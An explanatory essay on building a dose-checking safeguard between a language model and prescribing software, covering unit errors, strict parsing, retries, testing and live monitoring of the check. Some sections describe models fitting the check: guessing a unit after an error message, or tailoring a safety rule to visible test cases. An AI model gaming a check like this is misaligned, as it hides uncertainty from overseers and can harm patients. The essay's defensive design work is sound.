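Asking programmers to label units would cover more code, but they often mislabel them. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018) asked 71 programmers to choose units for variables in code samples. The programmers chose correctly only 51% of the time, and a correct choice took them 136 seconds on average. They were reading unfamiliar code, and the people who wrote it would presumably do better. Still, a type checker with wrong labels can pass a faulty program or reject a sound one.

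Accuracy rose to 73% when the suggested unit was right and fell to 28% when it was wrong. These figures are useful because the case against default units in hospitals rests mainly on incidents like the Septra overdose in San Francisco. On these figures, a suggestion improves overall accuracy if it is right more than about 51% of the time, and most defaults easily meet that standard. But errors then concentrate in the unusual cases where the default is wrong, and people make them more often in those cases than they would with no default. Leaving the unit blank is therefore better where a single error can kill, even though it requires extra clicks.

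### Prevention, detection and noticing

The measurements can now test the usual ranking:

| Remedy | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line marked on a syringe | carer cannot misread the number or unit | 100% correct doses, against 37% with spoken instructions |
| Required fields in an order | software does not accept an incomplete order | procedural errors down by more than 90%, no significant fall in clinical errors |
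| Unit-aware types | checker rejects mixed units if the labels are right | programmers chose the right label 51% of the time |
| Hard pump limit | pump detects and blocks the dose | 160 attempts blocked, but 13% of infusions outside the library |
| Soft pump limit | pump detects the dose and a nurse responds | 79% of high-dose alerts overridden |
| Education about abbreviations | prescriber remembers | unsafe abbreviations down by a quarter |

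The syringe study is the best evidence for the ranking, because it compared prevention with instruction for the same task. The pump evidence also supports the ranking, but the comparison is less fair because doses above a hard limit are more extreme than doses above a soft one, and many of the soft-limit overrides were justified.

Metric-only labels fit the ranking less well. They should rank near the top because they prevent parents from confusing two units, but replacing a cup with a syringe reduced errors much more. The ranking compares remedies for a particular error and ignores how common that error is, and most of the parents' mistakes had little to do with units.

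A remedy's place in the ranking also matters less than how many cases it reaches. For a pump limit, the chance of stopping an error is roughly the product of three shares: infusions that use the library, such errors that exceed the limit, and alerts that nurses act on. With Cincinnati's figures for nurses and Helsinki's for limits, a soft limit would stop about 7% of twofold errors (0.87 × 0.375 × 0.21) and 18% of tenfold errors. These estimates are crude because they combine data from two hospitals and assume that nurses respond to real errors as they do to other alerts. A hard limit that caught every tenfold error would stop 87% of them in Cincinnati, but only 66% in Bogotá. To improve on that, a hospital has to increase the share of infusions that use the library, which in Cincinnati meant adding the fluids that nurses could not find there.

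## Designing the boundary between a language model and its safeguard

The Cincinnati pumps could not check an infusion that a nurse started outside the drug library. A developer who connects a language model to prescribing software can avoid that gap by building a single route from the model to the pharmacy and putting the dose check on it. The dose that the check reads must be the same one that the model proposed and the pharmacy receives.

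The levothyroxine safeguard did neither reliably, because it kept the first number in the model's text and dropped the unit. The pseudocode below is a replacement for a clinic that allows doses of 12.5 to 200 micrograms a day.

```
micrograms_in = { "ug": 1, "mg": 1000 }

to_ug(q):  return q.value * micrograms_in[q.unit]

lowest  = to_ug({ value: 12.5, unit: "ug" })
highest = to_ug({ value: 200,  unit: "ug" })

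check(reply):
    order = parse(reply)     // whole reply: drug, value, unit, basis
    if order is invalid or incomplete:      stop
    if order.drug is not "levothyroxine":   stop
    if order.basis is not "per day":        stop
    dose = to_ug(order)
    if lowest <= dose and dose <= highest:
        send({ drug: "levothyroxine", value: dose,
               unit: "ug", basis: "per day" })
    else:                                   stop
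```

Here "stop" ends the check, holds the order and records the reason.

### Separate fields and standard units

The model now fills in a record with four required fields. The unit field keeps the label the old extractor dropped. The basis field records whether 100 micrograms is per day, per dose or per kilogram. Both fields accept only values from a closed list, so later programs don't have to interpret free text.

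The unit codes come from UCUM, a coding system in which every valid expression has one meaning that software can compute. Older standards did not guarantee this. Schadow and McDonald (2024) point out in *The Unified Code for Units of Measure* that "cd" could mean a candela or a hundredth of a day. UCUM's code for a microgram is "ug". The common American abbreviation, "mcg", is invalid because a unit can have only one prefix. Codes are case-sensitive, so "mg" is a milligram and "Mg" is a megagram, or metric ton. Small systems may use a fixed table of codes and conversion factors instead of the full grammar, and this check needs only two entries.

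UCUM can express some bases, such as "ug/d" for micrograms per day, but it has no unit for a dose. A developer might try "ug/{dose}", but UCUM treats text in curly braces as a comment, and fully conformant software must discard it, which leaves plain "ug". The basis therefore needs its own field.

Health software often exchanges measurements in FHIR, a standard from HL7. A FHIR quantity has fields for a value, a readable unit, a coded unit, the coding system, and a comparator such as "<". In HL7's *Example StructureDefinition/Quantity (XML)*, all five are optional, and the only rule connecting them is that a coded unit requires a coding system. A bare 100 is therefore a valid FHIR quantity, and so is one with "mg" as the readable unit and "ug" as the coded unit. HL7 recommends UCUM unit codes for these quantities, and a stricter HL7 definition for laboratory results requires them. A developer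 who uses FHIR for doses should add a similar requirement and reject comparators, because software that overlooks the sign would read "<200" as 200.

The list of units also needs an entry for "not stated". If a doctor's note gives the dose as "100" and constrained decoding allows only "ug" and "mg", the model has to guess, and its guess looks the same as a unit copied from the note. With "not stated" available, the model can report that the unit is missing and the check can stop.

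### From the model's reply to the pharmacy's order

The parser reads the whole reply before the software does anything else with it. It accepts only a single record with exactly four fields and a positive number in digits. It rejects any reply with text around the record, so it cannot take a number from an explanation, such as the 1.5 units of leftover insulin in Sarkar's example.

This design follows language-theoretic security, which defines a program's acceptable input with a grammar and rejects everything else. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, warns against "shotgun parsing", the practice of scattering input checks through the code that uses the input. A late check may find an error only after the program has acted on part of the input, for instance by updating the patient's medication list. The team examined 47 security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption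 library, and estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. They linked 13 to scattered checks and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. These are judgments by advocates of the approach, and they concern security flaws rather than wrong units.

Unit conversion should happen once, in code. Models sometimes fail to convert a unit and sometimes convert one needlessly, so the prompt should tell the model to copy the value and unit exactly as they appear in the note. The same function should convert both the dose and the limits, so that a clinic's cap stored as 0.2 with the unit "mg" becomes 200 micrograms.

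The range check then compares micrograms with micrograms. The lower limit is still useful because the model can attach the wrong unit. If the note lists 0.1 mg and the model writes 0.1 with "ug", the dose is below the lower limit of 12.5 micrograms and the check stops it.

The safeguard's condition specifies what to allow, and the safeguard stops everything else. Stopping a dose if it is "too low or too high" can fail open, even though it looks equivalent. Many programming languages represent the result of an invalid calculation with a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value is smaller or larger than a limit comes out false. The safeguard would therefore let it through.

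The pharmacy receives the quantity that passed the check, in micrograms, instead of the model's original text. This prevents the wrong-label error, in which the rule and the dispensing system read the same dose in different units. Momot and colleagues describe a similar error on Android phones, where the program that verified an app and the program that installed it read the same file differently. The fix included giving both programs the same parser.

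The safeguard stops the order if anything is missing, such as the drug's limits, or if the check itself crashes. The calculator library in the clinical experiments likewise gave no answer for formulas that nobody had coded. The developer should also look up what the library that runs the check does by default when a check fails to run, since some libraries let the request through. Stopping the order works for levothyroxine, but an insulin controller would need a safer fallback.

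Researchers have measured the benefit of only some of these steps:

| Step | Error it removes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate required fields | missing unit, day mistaken for dose | measured in hospitals: over 90% fewer unclear or incomplete orders, no significant fall in wrong doses |
| Parse the whole reply | number taken from an explanation | engineering judgment; experiments show that the choice of extractor matters, but not that this one is best |
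| Convert once, in code | failed or needless conversion | measured: a calculator library made no errors on 440 cases when given the right values |
| Limits on both sides | safe dose with its unit label swapped | arithmetic: catches every swap of milligrams and micrograms |
| Send the checked quantity | safeguard and pharmacy read different doses | engineering judgment |
| Stop when anything is missing | default approves an unchecked dose | engineering judgment, based on the harm of stopping and of acting |

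### Four doses through the new check

The old safeguard gave a wrong or arbitrary verdict in three of the original cases:

| Model's output | Old verdict | Record the new check receives | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 mg" | allow | 1, mg, per day | stop, because 1,000 micrograms is above 200 |
| "100 micrograms", with the cap stored as 0.2 mg | block | 100, ug, per day | send, because the cap becomes 200 micrograms |
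| "one hundred micrograms" | default decides | no number in the value field | stop, then ask the model again |

Suppose a patient takes 100 micrograms a day, and the doctor's note also mentions an earlier dose of 150. The model returns 150, "ug" and "per day". The record is complete, the unit is correct and the dose is within the range, so the pharmacy receives an order for 150 micrograms. The patient gets 50% more than the doctor intended, even though every step worked as designed.

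A range based on the patient's current dose, 75 to 125 micrograms, would stop this order. The software has to take the current dose from a reliable source, such as the pharmacy's record, because a model that supplied both doses could make the same mistake in each. Even the narrower range would allow an order for 125 micrograms in place of 100.

### Strict or tolerant parsing

Strict parsing goes against a well-known rule of Internet engineering. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early Internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. He expected people to interpret an imperfect specification differently, and tolerance helped their programs work together anyway. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) points out that his 1980 standard for one of the Internet's basic protocols required programs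 to accept messages with technical errors "where the meaning is still clear".

A safeguard that accepts varied wording seems to suit language models. A model may write "100 mcg", "100 µg daily" or "100 micrograms once a day", and a pharmacist would understand all three. Rejecting them causes delay without making anyone safer.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against tolerance in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) because when programs silently accept faulty input, the faults persist and newer programs have to work around them. In one case, a bug in widely used servers made them drop the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, so developers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering the bug. Thomson and Schinazi prefer that the receiver send an explicit error message, which helps the sender's developers find and fix the fault.

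Sassaman and colleagues replace Postel's rule with one that begins "Be definite about what you accept." They argue that nobody can judge the clarity of a message by itself, because it depends on what other messages are possible. For example, "1,000 micrograms" looks clear both to an American, who reads it as one thousand, and to a German, who may read it as one. A tolerant parser has to guess which amount the writer meant.

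Listing the permitted variations in the specification resolves much of the dispute. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish tolerance of unexpected input from a specification that deliberately allows several ways to express the same thing. The developer can add "mcg" and "µg" to the table as synonyms for "ug", since neither has another plausible meaning in a prescription. Unicode has two different characters that look like "µ", so the table needs both. "1,000" stays off the list. Strict parsing need not mean a fixed vocabulary, since *CBCL* (2026), a message format based on language-theoretic security, lets AI agents extend their language while running.

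Strictness is easier to apply to a language model than on the Internet in that errors can be corrected sooner. A faulty server may stay in use for years, while a model can respond to an error message within seconds and a developer can change the prompt the same day. However, repairing a server removes its fault for good, whereas a model that wrote valid records all week may break the format tomorrow, so a strict safeguard will always have to refuse some records. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to systems that people can update. The board that published the document did not approve it unanimously, because of concerns about how broadly the advice applies.

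For doses, the argument for strictness is stronger, because a wrong guess can injure someone, while a rejected record usually causes a delay of a few seconds. Doctors can still write as they like, because the model interprets their free text and the restrictions apply only to what it passes to the safeguard.

### Responses to six kinds of failure

After rejecting a reply, the system has to do something next, and the right response depends on what went wrong. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with executable rules, distinguish six kinds of failure. The levothyroxine examples in this table are additions:

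| Failure | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | state the problem and ask again, up to a fixed number of times, then stop | "one hundred" in the value field |
| Not grounded | reject the statement and record why | the model quotes a sentence that is not in the note |
| Not allowed | refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn | 1 mg a day |
| Incomplete | work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown | no basis |
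| Failed call | stop and record why; do not count it as an unclear answer | the model does not reply in time |
| Plausible but wrong | no check of the reply can detect it; use grounding, a second reader or a person | 150 micrograms instead of 100 |

The system retries automatically only when the model's reply is in the wrong format, and it limits the number of attempts. At its most predictable setting, a model gives the same reply to the same input, so each retry has to include the faulty reply and an explanation of the problem. If the same error comes back, the system should stop before it reaches the limit.

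The wording of the explanation affects how often the model corrects its error. Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft rules in a formal language and sent faulty drafts back for repair. Starting from the same drafts, the first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'" and in all 10 when the message named the fix. In a larger test, naming the fix raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. These tests covered only syntax errors in rules, but the benefit probably carries over to badly formatted doses. "Write the value in digits" would be a good message for those, but adding "for example 100" would be risky because the model might copy the 100.

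Handschuh and colleagues also rule out silent correction. If a model answers "ja" where the format requires "yes", their design rejects the reply, because converting it would be guessing. Software may correct a value without querying the model again only if trusted facts determine the right one, and it must record the reason. A published list of synonyms meets that standard because anyone can read the rule that turned "mcg" into "ug", but clipping 1,000 micrograms to the cap of 200 fails it because nothing in the record shows that 200 was the right dose.

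Hidden corrections can also make a system fail open. The catalogue describes a hackathon program in which a function rewrote a model's verdicts before they reached the rules. When the model was unreachable, the function recorded the verdict as "yes". Another entry describes a system that recorded a reply as "clean" when it was not valid JSON.

Telling an agent why an action was refused is useful when it has many permitted actions to choose from, but doses need more caution. A model told that 1,000 micrograms exceeds the limit of 200 may simply propose 200. It is better to send an out-of-range dose to a person, along with the model's original reply.

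The final row describes the 150-microgram order. Handschuh and colleagues include this kind of failure to make clear that a passed check does not rule it out. In their main grounding method, the model quotes its source, and ordinary code then checks that the quotation appears there and contains the value. This would catch an invented dose, but not this error, because 150 appears in the note. Detecting it requires a person or system that knows which dose is current.

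### Needless refusals

Strict checks also reject good answers. In one of Handschuh and colleagues' tests, an open model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values correctly by itself and 45% under a strict quotation rule. The model often had the right value but could not quote the source exactly. They conclude that an acceptance rule has to suit the model's ability to quote, and a developer should test this before adopting a rule.

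A different experiment shows a much better trade. A hackathon team built an agent to pay invoices and tested it on 500 synthetic ones, of which 300 should not have been paid. They combined the model's verdict with fixed checks so that the stricter verdict always won and a missing verdict counted as "hold":

| Method | Bad invoices paid, of 300 | Bad invoices paid in a blind test, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
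| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Fixed checks alone | 89 | 174 |
| Stricter of the two | 0 | 29 |

The combination held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. Avoiding 178 bad payments is well worth five extra delays. The blind test is the more realistic guide because the team ran it before adding some of the later checks. In that test, the combination still paid about 5% of the bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the experiment.

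The new check should avoid some of the needless alerts that hospital staff learned to dismiss, because format errors go back to the model and the clinician doesn't see most of them. Constrained decoding should also make format errors rare. The clinician mainly sees alerts about missing information and out-of-range doses, which deserve attention more often than format errors do.

Some patients will need more than 200 micrograms a day, and the check will stop every one of their prescriptions. The clinic should be able to record an exception once for each of these patients, with a reason and a new limit. The Cincinnati pumps had no setting for such exceptions.

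### Retries that fix only the format

A retry can also turn a detected failure into an undetected one. Suppose the model leaves out the unit and receives the message "unit missing". The easiest way to satisfy the check is to add "ug", whether or not the note supports it. The second record is then valid, and only the first shows that the unit was in doubt.

*Language in the loop* systems that revise safety rules face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, software repeatedly sends a failed rule back to a model with a summary of the failure until the rule passes. According to the paper, the resulting rule can fit the observed cases without being justified. In its worked example, a rule treats a car as safe when the vehicle ahead is less than 5.0 units away, but a test at 4.2 fails and one at 4.0 passes.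 The model changes the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both tests but implies that following more closely makes a car safer.

Several precautions reduce the risk with doses. The retry can repeat the original note and the instruction that "not stated" is an acceptable answer. The software can compare the two replies and stop if a field that the error message did not mention has changed. If the message concerned the unit and the value went from 0.1 to 100, the model may have converted the dose or given a different one. The software should keep both replies so that a reviewer can see what happened. These precautions rest on engineering judgment, and none detects a guessed unit that looks reasonable.

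Hiding part of the test from the model also helps. When Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft a rule from a policy sentence, the model saw the error messages but not the six cases used to test the rule, so it could not have tailored the rule to them. All five runs produced a rule that passed every case, three at the first attempt and two after the model fixed a syntax error. A check on a single dose has no hidden cases, but the software can at least avoid revealing the limits. Developers should be equally careful if they later train a model on replies that passed the check, since this would reward any valid record, including one with the wrong dose.

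### Tests with swapped units

A developer can make test cases by taking a correct order and changing one thing at a time. Each change determines the right answer, so nobody has to judge the cases afterwards. Handschuh and colleagues recommend fixing the cases and the pass criteria before the first run, because a team that chooses them after seeing the results can be measuring agreement with itself.

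| Test order | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ug per day | none | sends 100 ug |
| 0.1 mg per day | same dose in another unit | sends 100 ug |
| 100 mg per day | unit swapped, number kept | stops |
| 0.1 ug per day | unit swapped, number kept | stops |
| 100 per day | unit removed | stops |
| 100 ug per kg | basis changed | stops |
| 175 ug per day | weekly total for a patient on 25 ug a day | sends 175 ug: a known gap |

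The first two orders must produce identical results, as unit-aware types guarantee inside a program. The last order passes because 175 is within the range. It should stay in the test set as a documented gap so nobody assumes the check covers this case.

Feeding these records directly to the check tests only the code. A second set of tests should start with doctors' notes, some with doses in milligrams and some without units, and compare the order the pharmacy receives with the correct one. Only this second set helps estimate *p*, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. Nobody ran this kind of end-to-end test on the Mars orbiter's thruster file.

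### Watching the live check

A check that passed every test can still stop working later, for example if someone disconnects it during an update. To detect this, the software can regularly send a known-bad order through the live check, such as 1 mg a day for a fictitious patient, and raise an alarm if the order gets through. The test order must follow the same route as real orders, or the test proves little. The pharmacy's software must also recognize the fictitious patient and refuse to dispense, in case the check fails.

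An alarm that sounds when a rule stops firing is simpler but less reliable. If a rule normally stops six orders a week, and the orders are independent, the chance of a week with none is about *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25%, so such a week should be investigated. If the rule normally fires once a month, the chance of a month with none is 37%, so a quiet month means very little. The probability falls below 1% only after nearly five quiet months. The known-bad orders are therefore needed most for rare rules, which often guard against the worst errors.

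Sometimes a rule fires and the software records the result, but no later step uses it. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "decorative check." Submitting a known-bad order exposes the fault if the tester checks what reaches the pharmacy instead of the log. Programs that analyze the rules without running them can find related faults before release. In Handschuh and colleagues' tests, such programs found every planted structural fault. Language models reviewed equivalent code and prompts, and with 64 rules they succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases at finding a rule that could never fire. These results favor using a conventional analyzer to find such rules.

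The orders that pass also need checking, because they include all the silent failures. A pharmacist could compare a random sample with the original notes. If 300 orders contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), which was the threshold for stopping in the earlier calculation. The software should also track how many orders arrive in each unit and how often the model answers "not stated", since a sudden change in either may be the first sign that the model or the notes have changed.

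Detailed records make faults easier to repair. Handschuh and colleagues tested a system that combined rules with a language model in a simulated telephone triage. The combined system was right in 243 of 280 runs, while the model alone was right in 274. Using the recorded verdicts and reasons, they traced the errors to a single cause in the part that judged callers' answers. After one correction, the combined system was right in 278 of the 280 runs and in 199 of 200 runs with new callers.

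Developers need to test again after any change to the model, prompt, schema, decoding software or table of limits. If they revise a check, they can run it on the model's saved replies to see quickly whether any verdict has changed. Saved replies can't be used to test a new model because they show only how the old one behaved. The new model has to process the notes again and produce fresh records, including for the notes with missing units, where it may guess more often than the old model did.
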